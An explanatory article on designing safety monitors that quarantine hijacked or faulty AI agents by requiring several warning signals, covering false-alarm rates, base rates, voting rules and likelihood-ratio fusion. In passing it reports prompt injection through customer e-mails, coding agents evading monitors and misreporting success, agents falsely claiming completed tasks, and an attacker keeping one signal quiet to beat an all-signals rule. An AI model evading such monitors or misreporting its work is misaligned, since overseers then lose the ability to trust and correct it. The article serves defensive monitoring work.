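# Requiring several warning signals before quarantine: false alarms and missed corruption in safety monitors

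## What a monitor decides and how it can be wrong

A safety monitor is a process that reads measurements of a component of a computer system and decides whether to act on that component. The component may be an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools), an update to a model, or a processor. The action considered here is quarantine, which means cutting the component off from the rest of the system until someone has examined it. Because measurements are imperfect, designers often let a monitor quarantine a component only when several warning signs appear together. This rule makes the monitor less likely to quarantine a healthy component, but it can also leave a bad one running if the trouble shows in only one measurement.

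A safety monitor looks for corrupted components, meaning ones that are compromised, poisoned or silently faulty. All others count as healthy. For example, a company might run an agent that answers customer e-mails and can look up orders, issue refunds and send messages. An attacker can plant instructions in an e-mail, and the agent is compromised if it follows them. The company monitors the agent with three signals, which are measurements that tend to differ between healthy and corrupted components. The first scores how unusual the agent's tool calls are compared with its own history, and the second does the same for the customer records it opens. The third is a classifier, a smaller model that scores how suspicious the agent's messages look. Each signal fires when its score crosses its threshold. An agent that issues a burst of odd refunds because the company has just recalled a product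 still counts as healthy.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends monitors of roughly this kind. It suggests tracking outbound e-mail and retrievals across customers for a support agent, and commit rates and executed commands for a coding agent. When an anomaly passes a set severity, an automatic routine saves the agent's memory and open sessions, removes all permissions from its account, and notifies the workflows that depend on it. Stopping the process alone would not be enough, because it could restart with the same identity and permissions.

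### One threshold, two errors

A signal's false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases on which it fires, and its detection rate is the share of corrupted cases on which it fires. Corrupted cases on which it doesn't fire are misses. Testers can't calculate either rate from a day's alarms because they don't yet know which agents are healthy, so they estimate both rates using cases whose state they already know.

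Practitioners also use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false. For example, ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports on a survey in which respondents handled 342 alarms a day on average, and about a third of those alarms were false. The two rates can differ greatly, since a detector can fire on only 1% of healthy cases while 99% of its alarms are false.

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more corrupted agents. Suppose the message classifier's scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for healthy agents and one, centered at a higher score, for corrupted agents. Suppose also that at the current threshold the classifier flags 5% of healthy agents and 90% of corrupted ones. The centers of the curves are then about 2.9 standard deviations apart, which determines the error rates at every other threshold.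 If the company raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 1% of healthy agents, detection drops to 73%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it drops to 43%. If the company instead lowers the threshold to detect 98% of corrupted agents, the classifier also flags about a fifth of healthy ones.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that the signal never fires, to the upper right, where it always fires. A signal that carries no information about corruption follows the straight diagonal between the corners, which an operator could match by flagging cases at random with a fixed probability. The curve of a good signal climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Researchers often summarize the curve by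 the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative signal and 1 for a perfect one. Changing the threshold moves the monitor to a different point on the curve but does not raise the curve itself.

The curve also depends on which cases the signal is used on. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. When they masked the names of all the tools one detector had seen in training, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. AWS similarly warns against using one threshold for every type of agent, because normal behavior for a coding agent is very different from that of a support agent.

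### Why most alarms are false when corruption is rare

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the agent is corrupted. This probability is the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are corrupted, which the ROC curve does not show.

Say the monitor makes 100,000 checks and 1 in 1,000 of them concerns a corrupted agent. That makes 100 corrupted cases and 99,900 healthy ones. At a detection rate of 90% the signal fires on 90 of the corrupted cases. At a false-alarm rate of 5% it fires on 4,995 of the healthy ones. Of 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, and the precision is 1.8%. The alarm is not worthless, since it has raised the probability of corruption about eighteenfold, from 0.1%. But a monitor that quarantined on it would isolate more than 55 healthy cases for every corrupted one. In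 general:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

When corruption is rare, most alarms come from healthy cases, which keeps precision (the share of alarms that are correct) low. In the example, detecting every corrupted case would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it.

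People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson applied the point to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with about 100,000 loggable events a day, two of them real intrusions. A detector that caught both and fired on 1 in 100,000 harmless events would raise about one false alarm a day, so two alarms in three would be real. If it fired on 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day against two true ones. He concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he compared the low false-alarm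 rate required with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, though he doubted how far their results would carry over to real networks.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and a different one changes the precision considerably. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misreporting of success in about as many. At a base rate of 2%, the signal in the running example would have a precision of 27%, which would make the false alarms much easier to tolerate. But the 2% figure covers agents that misbehaved in coding work. Abbasi and colleagues say the share of agents that are hijacked is unknown, though they expect it to be small.

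Most of the detectors they tested had a precision below 27%, even with attacks in 2% of sessions. One detector with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879 caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of healthy sessions, for a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts to each true one. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the mix of healthy sessions, because it flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless ones chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. With one underlying model, its precision was 32% on one benchmark (with a wide margin of error) and 5% on another.

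Published precision figures are often much higher, because the test sets contain a large share of attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports 97% to 99% precision for detectors of agents that fail at their tasks, on test runs of which 87% were failures. For a combined detector that flags 10% of healthy runs, it calculates a precision of 25% if one run in twenty fails, and 6% if one in a hundred does. Because precision depends on the base rate, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehavior, reports precision at a stated base rate.

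A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that flags the calls in which an agent leaks information. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. The figure would have been 69% if the flags had been independent, but they cluster. A monitor that quarantined an agent at its first flagged call would have interrupted more than half of the episodes, despite the low per-call rate.

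Raising the threshold does improve precision. The table applies the two bell curves described above to the same 100,000 checks.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 98 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21% | 21 | 10 | 68% |

When the monitor is strict enough that most of its alarms are real, it misses nearly four in five corrupted agents. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because real scores seldom follow such neat curves and the bottom rows depend on the most extreme healthy scores, where testers have the fewest cases. But for any signal whose healthy and corrupted scores overlap, making the monitor stricter to reduce false alarms also makes it miss more corrupted agents.

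### What each error costs

A false alarm stops the support agent from working. Customers wait, and the company loses the agent's capacity until someone clears it. AWS suggests requiring more than one person to approve restoring an agent, which is sensible but adds to the work each false alarm creates. If clearing an agent took ten minutes, clearing the 4,995 false alarms in the example would take more than 800 hours.

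False alerts can overwhelm analysts, who then tend to miss real attacks. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) describe this as alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue, in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* In one company's network, they recorded 15,060 alerts in a week from six rules of a single tool. Estimates of the total number of alerts per day vary widely. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, gives a figure of more than 3,000 for enterprises, while *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at roughly 100 and the largest near 1,000, and adds that no standard benchmark exists.

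Security staff do not investigate every alert they receive. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a survey of 250 security professionals whose teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average; 60% said that one such alert had later become a serious incident. The survey comes from Prophet Security, a vendor with products to sell, so it may somewhat overstate the problem. An independent paper, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), also reports that analysts fall into habits such as suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming by severity. It cites a measurement at one large operations center, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

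How quickly people stop trusting a monitor is less clear. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of power stations and mills, which suggested that most operators have lost trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Ndichu and colleagues still rely on reports from analysts and practitioners for evidence that frequent false alarms worsen analysts' judgment. If staff skip 28% of alarms at random, they check only about 65 of the 90 true alarms in the example, so a signal that detects 90% of corruption in tests catches about 65% in use.

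Using a language model to review system logs does not obviously help. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models logs of harmless and malicious activity. The models did well at spotting stolen data, but on the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack.

A miss does no harm at first, but the hijacked agent keeps its permissions, continues to open records and send messages, and passes its output to other systems that rely on it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied a related fault, in which agents declare a task complete when the records show otherwise. In simulated airline and retail customer service, such claims made up nearly half of all failures. The customer believes a refund is on its way, and nobody checks until the damage has accumulated.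 The main asymmetry between the two errors is that the direct harm from a false alarm largely stops when someone clears the agent, while the harm from a miss can keep growing until someone notices.

An operator with one noisy signal therefore faces a dilemma. As *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* states, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Weighting each error by the harm it causes helps the operator choose a threshold, and a response milder than quarantine makes a false alarm less harmful, but neither makes the signal better at distinguishing healthy agents from corrupted ones.

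Requiring a second signal might remove false alarms without losing true ones. Uetz and colleagues describe a PDF reader that crashes, a new user account, and heavy outbound traffic. Each happens on healthy machines and might not justify an analyst's time, but all three on one machine within a day might mean that malware has got in and is sending data out. Similarly, an agent that opens unusual customer records and also writes suspicious messages looks worse than an agent that does only one of these things.

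## How requiring agreement lowers false alarms

The simplest way to combine signals is to count how many fire. Engineers have long done this in sensor networks, where each sensor sends a yes or no to a central unit that makes the decision. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, describes the usual counting rules. Under a k-of-n rule, the monitor acts if at least k of the n signals fire. The extremes are the all-signals rule (AND), where k equals n, and the any-signal rule (OR), where k is 1.

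Under an any-signal rule, unusual tool calls alone are enough to quarantine the support agent. An all-signals rule also requires the records the agent opens and the messages it writes to look wrong, while a two-of-three rule requires any two of these three signals.

### Error rates of the counting rules

The error rates of these rules are easy to calculate if the signals are conditionally independent. This means that among healthy agents, knowing whether one signal fired doesn't help predict whether another will, and the same is true among corrupted agents. The signals can still often fire together across all agents, because corruption sets off all of them.

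Let p be the probability that a signal fires. For healthy agents p is the signal's false-alarm rate, and for corrupted agents it is the detection rate, so the same formulas give both rates for the combined rule:

all signals fire: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

at least one fires: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

at least k of n fire, if all have the same p: the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

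The any-signal formula multiplies each signal's probability of staying silent to get the probability that none fires, then subtracts that from 1. In the k-of-n formula, pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ is the probability that one particular set of i signals fires while the rest stay silent, and C(n, i) is the number of such sets. If the signals have different rates, the operator has to calculate the probability of each combination separately and add them up. For example, a two-of-three rule has a false-alarm rate of 0.64% if its signals have rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. More than three quarters of that comes from the two noisier signals firing without the third.

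The any-signal formula also explains why a low false-alarm rate per call can become a high one per episode. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) applies the formula to a monitor that raises an alarm if any step of an agent's work looks bad, and concludes that checking more steps improves detection mainly by allowing more false alarms, unless the extra steps add evidence.

### Three signals worked through

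Suppose each of the support agent's three signals has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, and the signals are conditionally independent. For a healthy agent, the probability that a particular pair of signals fires and the third doesn't is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.24%. There are three such pairs, so exactly two signals fire with probability 0.71%. All three fire with probability 0.0125%. The two-of-three rule therefore has a false-alarm rate of 0.73%. The table applies each rule to the same 100,000 checks as before, 100 of which are of corrupted agents.

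| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 5% | 90% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 99.9% | 100 | 14,248 | 0.7% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 97.2% | 97 | 724 | 11.8% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 72.9% | 73 | 12 | 85% |

The two-of-three rule catches seven more corrupted agents than a single signal and raises about a seventh as many false alarms. At ten minutes each, staff would need about 120 hours to clear these false alarms, compared with more than 800 for a single signal. Requiring all three signals removes another 712 false alarms but misses 24 more corrupted agents. Alarms under this rule are usually right, but more than a quarter of the corrupted agents keep running. The rule still catches far more of them than an equally strict single signal would. With the bell curves used earlier,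 a single signal with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% catches only 21%.

Requiring two of three signals to agree can reduce both false alarms and missed corruption, because a majority vote reduces any error that each signal makes less than half the time. If each signal errs with probability e, the vote errs with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is lower than e by e × (1 − e) × (1 − 2e), a positive amount whenever e is below one half. With weaker signals, the vote can miss more corruption than a single signal would. If each signal caught only 40% of corrupted agents, two of three would catch 35%.

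*VSCOUT* (Martinez, 2026) uses a two-of-four rule to remove abnormal records from the history of an industrial process. The four indicators are a sudden shift in the data, a vote among several outlier detectors, a record's distance from the normal average, and how badly a neural network reconstructs the record. Martinez estimates the false-alarm rate by adding up the probabilities that both indicators fire in each of the six possible pairs. At 5% per indicator, the estimate is 1.5%. If the indicators are independent, the exact figure is 1.4%, because the sum counts some cases more than once. Under the same assumption, when each signal's false-alarm rate p is low, the false-alarm rate of a k-of-n rule is roughly proportional to pᵏ, so halving p cuts the rate of a two-of-n rule to about a quarter.

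The effect of adding signals depends on the rule for combining them. Nardelli, Ramezanipour and colleagues (2015), in *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks With Imperfect Sensing and Communication*, show that as the number of sensors grows, the all-signals rule ends up never firing, while the error rate of a majority rule approaches zero. With nine signals like those in the example, the all-signals rule would detect only 39% of corrupted agents. Requiring five of the nine would detect 99.9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%. These figures assume that the signals are independent, and an operator would struggle to find nine that are.

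Nardelli and colleagues also conclude that the all-signals rule does better than a majority when events are rare and sensors are few. In their example, three noisy sensors report over an unreliable link on an event that is present 12.7% of the time. The all-signals rule is wrong in 10.1% of cases, the majority rule in 12.9% and the any-signal rule in 38.3%. A system that never reported the event would be wrong in 12.7% of cases, slightly less often than the majority rule. But they count a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Counted this way, a monitor that never quarantined anything would make 100 errors in the support-agent example, while the two-of-three rule would make 727. An operator who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm should not choose a rule by this measure.

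### Why coincidence is evidence of corruption

False alarms on a healthy agent usually have separate causes. The record signal might fire because a customer has an unusual account, and the message classifier might fire because another customer asked about passwords. All three signals fire on a healthy agent only when three unrelated accidents happen together, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000. Corruption is a single cause that can set off all three signals, and in the example it does so 73% of the time.

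A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is how many times more probable an observation is if the agent is corrupted than if it is healthy. For one firing signal, the ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. If the signals are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply, so two firing signals give 324 and three give 5,832. The prior odds that an agent is corrupted are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 5,832 gives odds of about 5.8 to 1, which is the 85% precision in the table.

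The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this kind of reasoning a general principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). In a passage quoted in Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle*, he wrote that if two lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a blown fuse rather than suppose that both bulbs happened to burn out together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), he held that if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause. Each event must be more probable when the cause is present than when it is absent, and the events must be independent of each other in both cases. The calculations above use these conditions, with corruption as the cause and firing signals as the events.

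The entry works through Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors often eat together. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 80% if it is tainted and 10% if it isn't. If one actor is ill, the probability that the food was tainted rises from 10% to 47%. If both are ill, it rises to 88%, which leaves a 12% chance that the food was fine and they fell ill separately. Reichenbach's common cause principle explains why two kinds of event tend to occur together, but the common cause may not have been at work on a particular night. Similarly, about 12 of the 85 agents that the all-signals rule quarantines are healthy.

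### What the calculation assumes

These figures depend on the assumptions that the signals' errors are independent, that corruption affects every signal, and that the thresholds haven't changed since testers measured the rates. Any of these can fail.

A healthy agent can set off several signals for one innocent reason, such as a product recall that causes both odd refunds and unusual record searches. Shared causes like this can make the all-signals formula much less accurate than the any-signal formula. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports on two language models that screen requests for harmful content. Each flagged 1% of harmless requests, and at least one flagged 1.8%, close to the 1.99% that the any-signal formula predicts. So both flagged about 0.2% of harmless requests, roughly twenty times the 0.01% that the all-signals formula predicts. Martinez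 likewise warns that two of the four *VSCOUT* indicators tend to fire together and treats the formula as a first approximation.

Testers have to look for this overlap specifically among healthy cases. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compared different verdicts on the same agent runs. A monitor trained on run outcomes and a pass-or-fail check flagged the same 161 runs, compared with 93 expected if their verdicts were independent. The excess could come from shared mistakes or from both correctly recognizing the same failures.

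An attacker can also defeat the all-signals rule by keeping just one signal quiet, for example by using only ordinary tool calls.

Operators may lower thresholds to recover some of the detection a strict rule loses, so a fair comparison of rules has to hold the overall false-alarm rate equal. False-alarm rates can also change at fixed thresholds, as Abbasi and colleagues found when they masked the names of an agent's tools. Rules that require agreement magnify such changes. If every signal's false-alarm rate doubled to 10%, the two-of-three rule's rate would almost quadruple, to 2.8%. The all-signals rule's rate would rise eightfold, to 0.1%, and its precision would drop from 85% to 42% even if detection stayed the same.

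### Joining a sparse autoencoder with a hand-written rule

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested AND and OR on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model completed sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Each monitor had to detect when the model was about to give a particular name.

One monitor used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Munigety found features that responded strongly when a certain name was the right answer, and set the monitor to fire when such a feature crossed a threshold. The other monitor was a hand-written rule that found the repeated name in the sentence and selected the other one. Munigety tested each feature on 50 prompts in which the associated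 name was the right answer and 200 in which it did not appear, then repeated the test with unfamiliar places and objects, and with a reworded sentence. The results are averages over five features.

| Monitor | Detection rate, all tests | False alarms, familiar prompts | False alarms, new words | False alarms, reworded sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder alone | 100% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
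| Hand-written rule alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both must fire (AND) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either may fire (OR) | 100% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

On this test, AND did better than the sparse autoencoder alone but only as well as the hand-written rule, which was already perfect, so an operator could have removed the autoencoder without losing anything. The results therefore don't support Munigety's conclusion that AND was strictly better than either monitor alone.

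Munigety also attributes AND's success to the two monitors' errors being uncorrelated, but the test could not show this because the hand-written rule never raised a false alarm. It had little chance to, since it always chooses one of the two names in the sentence, and the negative prompts did not contain the name being monitored. A harder test would have included prompts in which that name appeared but was the wrong answer. Even then, the monitors would only have been detecting which name a small model would write in a fixed type of sentence, which is very different from detecting a compromised agent.

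Munigety also calculated costs for a less reliable hand-written rule, one that fails on 5% of queries. The hypothetical system drafts replies to customers and gets a name wrong in 2% of them. Each missed mistake costs $50 and each false alarm costs $0.42. Under these assumptions, the cheapest option was the sparse autoencoder alone with a higher threshold, which caught 99% of mistakes with almost no false alarms and cost $8.96 per 1,000 queries. Requiring both the rule and the autoencoder to flag a reply (AND) could catch at most about 94% of mistakes (0.95 × 0.99), and the missed mistakes alone would cost about $60 per 1,000 queries.

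OR became the lowest-cost option when Munigety raised the share of wrong names to 20%. Munigety also claims that AND is the best option when misses are weighted much more heavily than false alarms, but the paper's cost formula implies the opposite. AND can never detect more than either monitor alone, so giving misses more weight counts against it.

The paper's broader principle is sounder. Requiring both monitors to agree (AND) helps when they raise different false alarms, and accepting a signal from either (OR) helps when they miss different cases. This follows from the definitions, whether or not the monitors are independent. AND keeps only the false alarms that the monitors share, but it misses every case that either one misses. OR reduces misses to the cases that both monitors miss, at the expense of keeping all their false alarms. AND therefore works best with monitors that raise different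 false alarms and either miss few cases or miss the same ones. In the cost calculation, the autoencoder with the higher threshold had almost no false alarms left to remove, so requiring the hand-written rule to agree mostly added misses.

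## Choosing the thresholds and the number of signals

When every signal had the same fixed threshold, the three counting rules in the support-agent example had false-alarm rates between 0.0125% and 14.3%. Most operators can't choose freely from such a wide range, because their staff can examine only so many quarantined agents a day. This limit sets a false-alarm budget, which is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept for the whole rule. A fair comparison gives each rule the same budget and measures how much corruption it detects.

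The right threshold for each signal depends on how many signals the monitor requires. A monitor that requires two signals can use a looser threshold for each, because healthy agents seldom set off both at once. A monitor that acts on either signal needs stricter thresholds, because the false alarms of the two signals add up. In *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) describe the design problem as choosing the thresholds and the combining rule together to minimize missed detections, while keeping the false-alarm rate of the whole system within a set limit.

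### Two signals with a 1% budget

Suppose the company monitors two signals, the support agent's tool calls and the customer records it opens. The signals are conditionally independent. Among healthy agents, each signal's score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Corruption shifts both curves up by 2 standard deviations. The company allows a false-alarm rate of 1%.

With one signal, the threshold has to be 2.33 to keep false alarms to 1% of healthy agents. Corrupted scores center on 2, so only 37% of them exceed that threshold. With two signals under the any-signal rule, each signal can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, which puts each threshold at 2.57. Each signal then catches 28% of corrupted agents, and at least one of them catches 49%. Under the all-signals rule, each signal can have a false-alarm rate of 10%, because 10% of 10% is 1%. The threshold drops to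 1.28, each signal catches 76% of corrupted agents, and both fire on 58%.

The company could also add the two scores and apply one threshold to the total. The sum of two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the company would divide the total by √2 and again need a threshold of 2.33. Corruption raises the standardized total by 4/√2, or 2.83, so 69% of corrupted agents exceed the threshold.

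| Rule | Threshold, 1% budget | Detection, 1% budget | Detection, 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 2.33 | 37% | 14% |
| Any-signal | 2.57 each | 49% | 19% |
| All-signals | 1.28 each | 58% | 31% |
| Sum of scores | 2.33 on the standardized sum | 69% | 40% |

Leaving both thresholds at 2.33 would have reversed the ranking of the all-signals (AND) and any-signal (OR) rules. At that threshold, the any-signal rule detects 61% of corruption and the all-signals rule detects 14%, but the any-signal rule has a false-alarm rate of 2%, which is 200 times that of the all-signals rule.

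Even with equal budgets, the any-signal rule sometimes detects more corruption than the all-signals rule. For these two signals, it does so once the budget exceeds about 11%. It would also have the advantage if corruption moved only one signal.

The example uses equal thresholds for the two signals. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, prove that requiring equal thresholds does not increase the minimum expected loss when the two signals are independent and normally distributed. Designs with more signals are harder to optimize because each way of combining the signals needs its own search for the best thresholds. Viswanathan and Varshney report 168 ways to combine four yes-or-no signals and 7,581 ways to combine five, if an extra firing signal must never cancel an alarm.

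For two equally good signals, all of the gain from combining them comes from changing the thresholds. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) show in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that, at fixed thresholds, two equally good signals cannot beat one at the same false-alarm rate. Requiring both signals gives a lower false-alarm rate than using one, and accepting either gives a higher rate. To match the single signal's false-alarm rate, the system has to toss a fair coin whenever the two disagree, and its detection rate is then also the same. With three or more signals, counting can help even at fixed thresholds, as the two-of-three rule did. Gül and Zoubir (2016) point out in *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* that adding a fourth signal to a majority vote of three doesn't improve it if ties are settled by a coin toss.

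### Why the sum detects most

A threshold on the sum of the scores is the best possible rule in this example. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. According to the lemma, among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the highest detection rate acts when the likelihood ratio of the readings exceeds a threshold t, where t is the value that gives exactly that false-alarm rate.

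Each pair of scores that triggers quarantine raises the false-alarm rate by the pair's probability among healthy agents and the detection rate by its probability among corrupted agents. By the lemma, the operator gets the most detection by choosing these pairs in order of their ratio of detection to false alarms, highest first, and stopping when the false-alarm rate reaches its limit.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival whose false-alarm rate is no higher. Readings on which only the likelihood-ratio rule acts add more than t times as much to its detection rate as to its false-alarm rate, while readings on which only the rival acts add at most t times as much to the rival's. So the likelihood-ratio rule's detection rate is at least as high as the rival's, and the difference is at least t times the difference between their false-alarm rates.

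For a bell curve shifted by 2, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(2x − 2). Independent signals' ratios multiply, so two scores together have a ratio of:

e^(2(x₁ + x₂) − 4)

The likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the scores, so a threshold on the sum is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio. With a 1% budget, the threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 13.

The all-signals rule detects less corruption because it uses part of its false-alarm budget on agents with weak evidence against them. It quarantines an agent that scores 1.3 on both signals, although those scores are only 3.3 times as likely from a corrupted agent as from an uncorrupted one. It does not quarantine an agent that scores 4 on one signal and 1 on the other, although those scores are about 400 times as likely from a corrupted agent. A rule based on the sum of the two signals quarantines the second agent but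 not the first.

Reducing each score to yes or no discards information about the confidence level of each decision. Thomopoulos and colleagues give an example with four sensors, each with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Requiring two of the four to fire detects 99.95% of signals, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Summing the raw measurements instead detects 99.98%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. As a compromise, they propose that each sensor also send one or more bits indicating the confidence level of its decision, which brings performance close to that of the raw data.

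Another compromise is to read the signals in sequence. Viswanathan and Varshney show that two detectors in a chain, where the second uses the first one's decision, do at least as well as two that report separately. In the example above, the company could set the tool-call threshold at 1.6, then require a record score of about 1.07 if the tool-call signal had fired and 2.82 if it hadn't. This uses the same 1% budget and detects 61% of corruption, a little more than the all-signals rule. It also lets a very high record score trigger quarantine when the tool-call signal hasn't fired.

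### Weighting yes-or-no signals

Sometimes a monitor receives only yes-or-no verdicts, for example from a vendor's product that does not reveal its scores. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best way to combine such verdicts when the detectors' thresholds are fixed. If the signals are conditionally independent, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add. Each signal contributes to a weighted score according to its detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

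if the signal fires: ln(d / f)

if it stays silent: ln((1 − d) / (1 − f))

The monitor acts when the total exceeds a threshold. For any useful signal, the first term is positive and the second is negative, so a signal that does not fire counts as evidence of health.

If all signals have the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate, the weighted score depends only on how many signals fire. Setting a threshold on the score is then the same as choosing k in a k-of-n rule. For the support agent's three signals, each with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, a firing signal adds 2.89 to the score and a silent one subtracts 2.25.

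Counting signals can work badly when they are not equally reliable. Suppose the tool-call signal detects 90% of corrupted agents with a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the record signal and the message classifier each detect 60% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If only the tool-call signal fires, the readings are 18 times more probable if the agent is corrupted than if it is not. If only the other two fire, the readings are 3.6 times more probable. A two-of-three rule would quarantine the agent only in the second case, even though the evidence of corruption is weaker.

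| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call signal alone | 1.0% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 1.2% | 79% |
| Tool-call signal and at least one other | 0.19% | 76% |

The two-of-three rule misses more corruption and raises more false alarms than the tool-call signal alone. The weighted score gives the first rule in the table if the false-alarm budget is 1% and the last rule if it is 0.19%. The last rule detects almost as much corruption as the two-of-three rule, with about a sixth of the false alarms.

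To set the weights, the operator must know each signal's detection rate. Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi (2016), in *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches*, say that engineers seldom know this rate because it depends on the target's strength and position. They therefore treat the ideal weighted score as an upper limit on performance. Operators of safety monitors have the same problem, since detection rates depend on what attackers do. They can count signals without knowing these rates, which is a good reason to use counting when the signals seem about equally reliable.

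False-alarm rates are easier to obtain because they depend only on healthy cases. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013), an earlier paper by the same two authors, derives a rule that uses only these rates. When the verdicts arrive without transmission errors, its formula for unequal sensors gives a firing signal a weight of 1/√(f(1 − f)). In the example, this weight is 10 for the tool-call signal and 3.3 for each of the others, so the tool-call signal still outweighs the other two combined.

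A monitor could also estimate the missing rates while it runs. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a method that counts each detector's hits and false alarms by treating the combined decision of the other detectors as the truth. This is risky when only one detector can detect the corruption, because the method would count that detector's correct alarms as false.

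### A strong signal combined with a weak one

In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, John Daugman warns about combining tests that check a person's identity, for instance by voice or fingerprint. A match corresponds to a firing signal, a false accept to a false alarm, and a false reject to a miss. His example combines a weak test, which makes each kind of error in 1 of 100 cases, with a strong test, which makes each in 1 of 1,000. He considers 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users.

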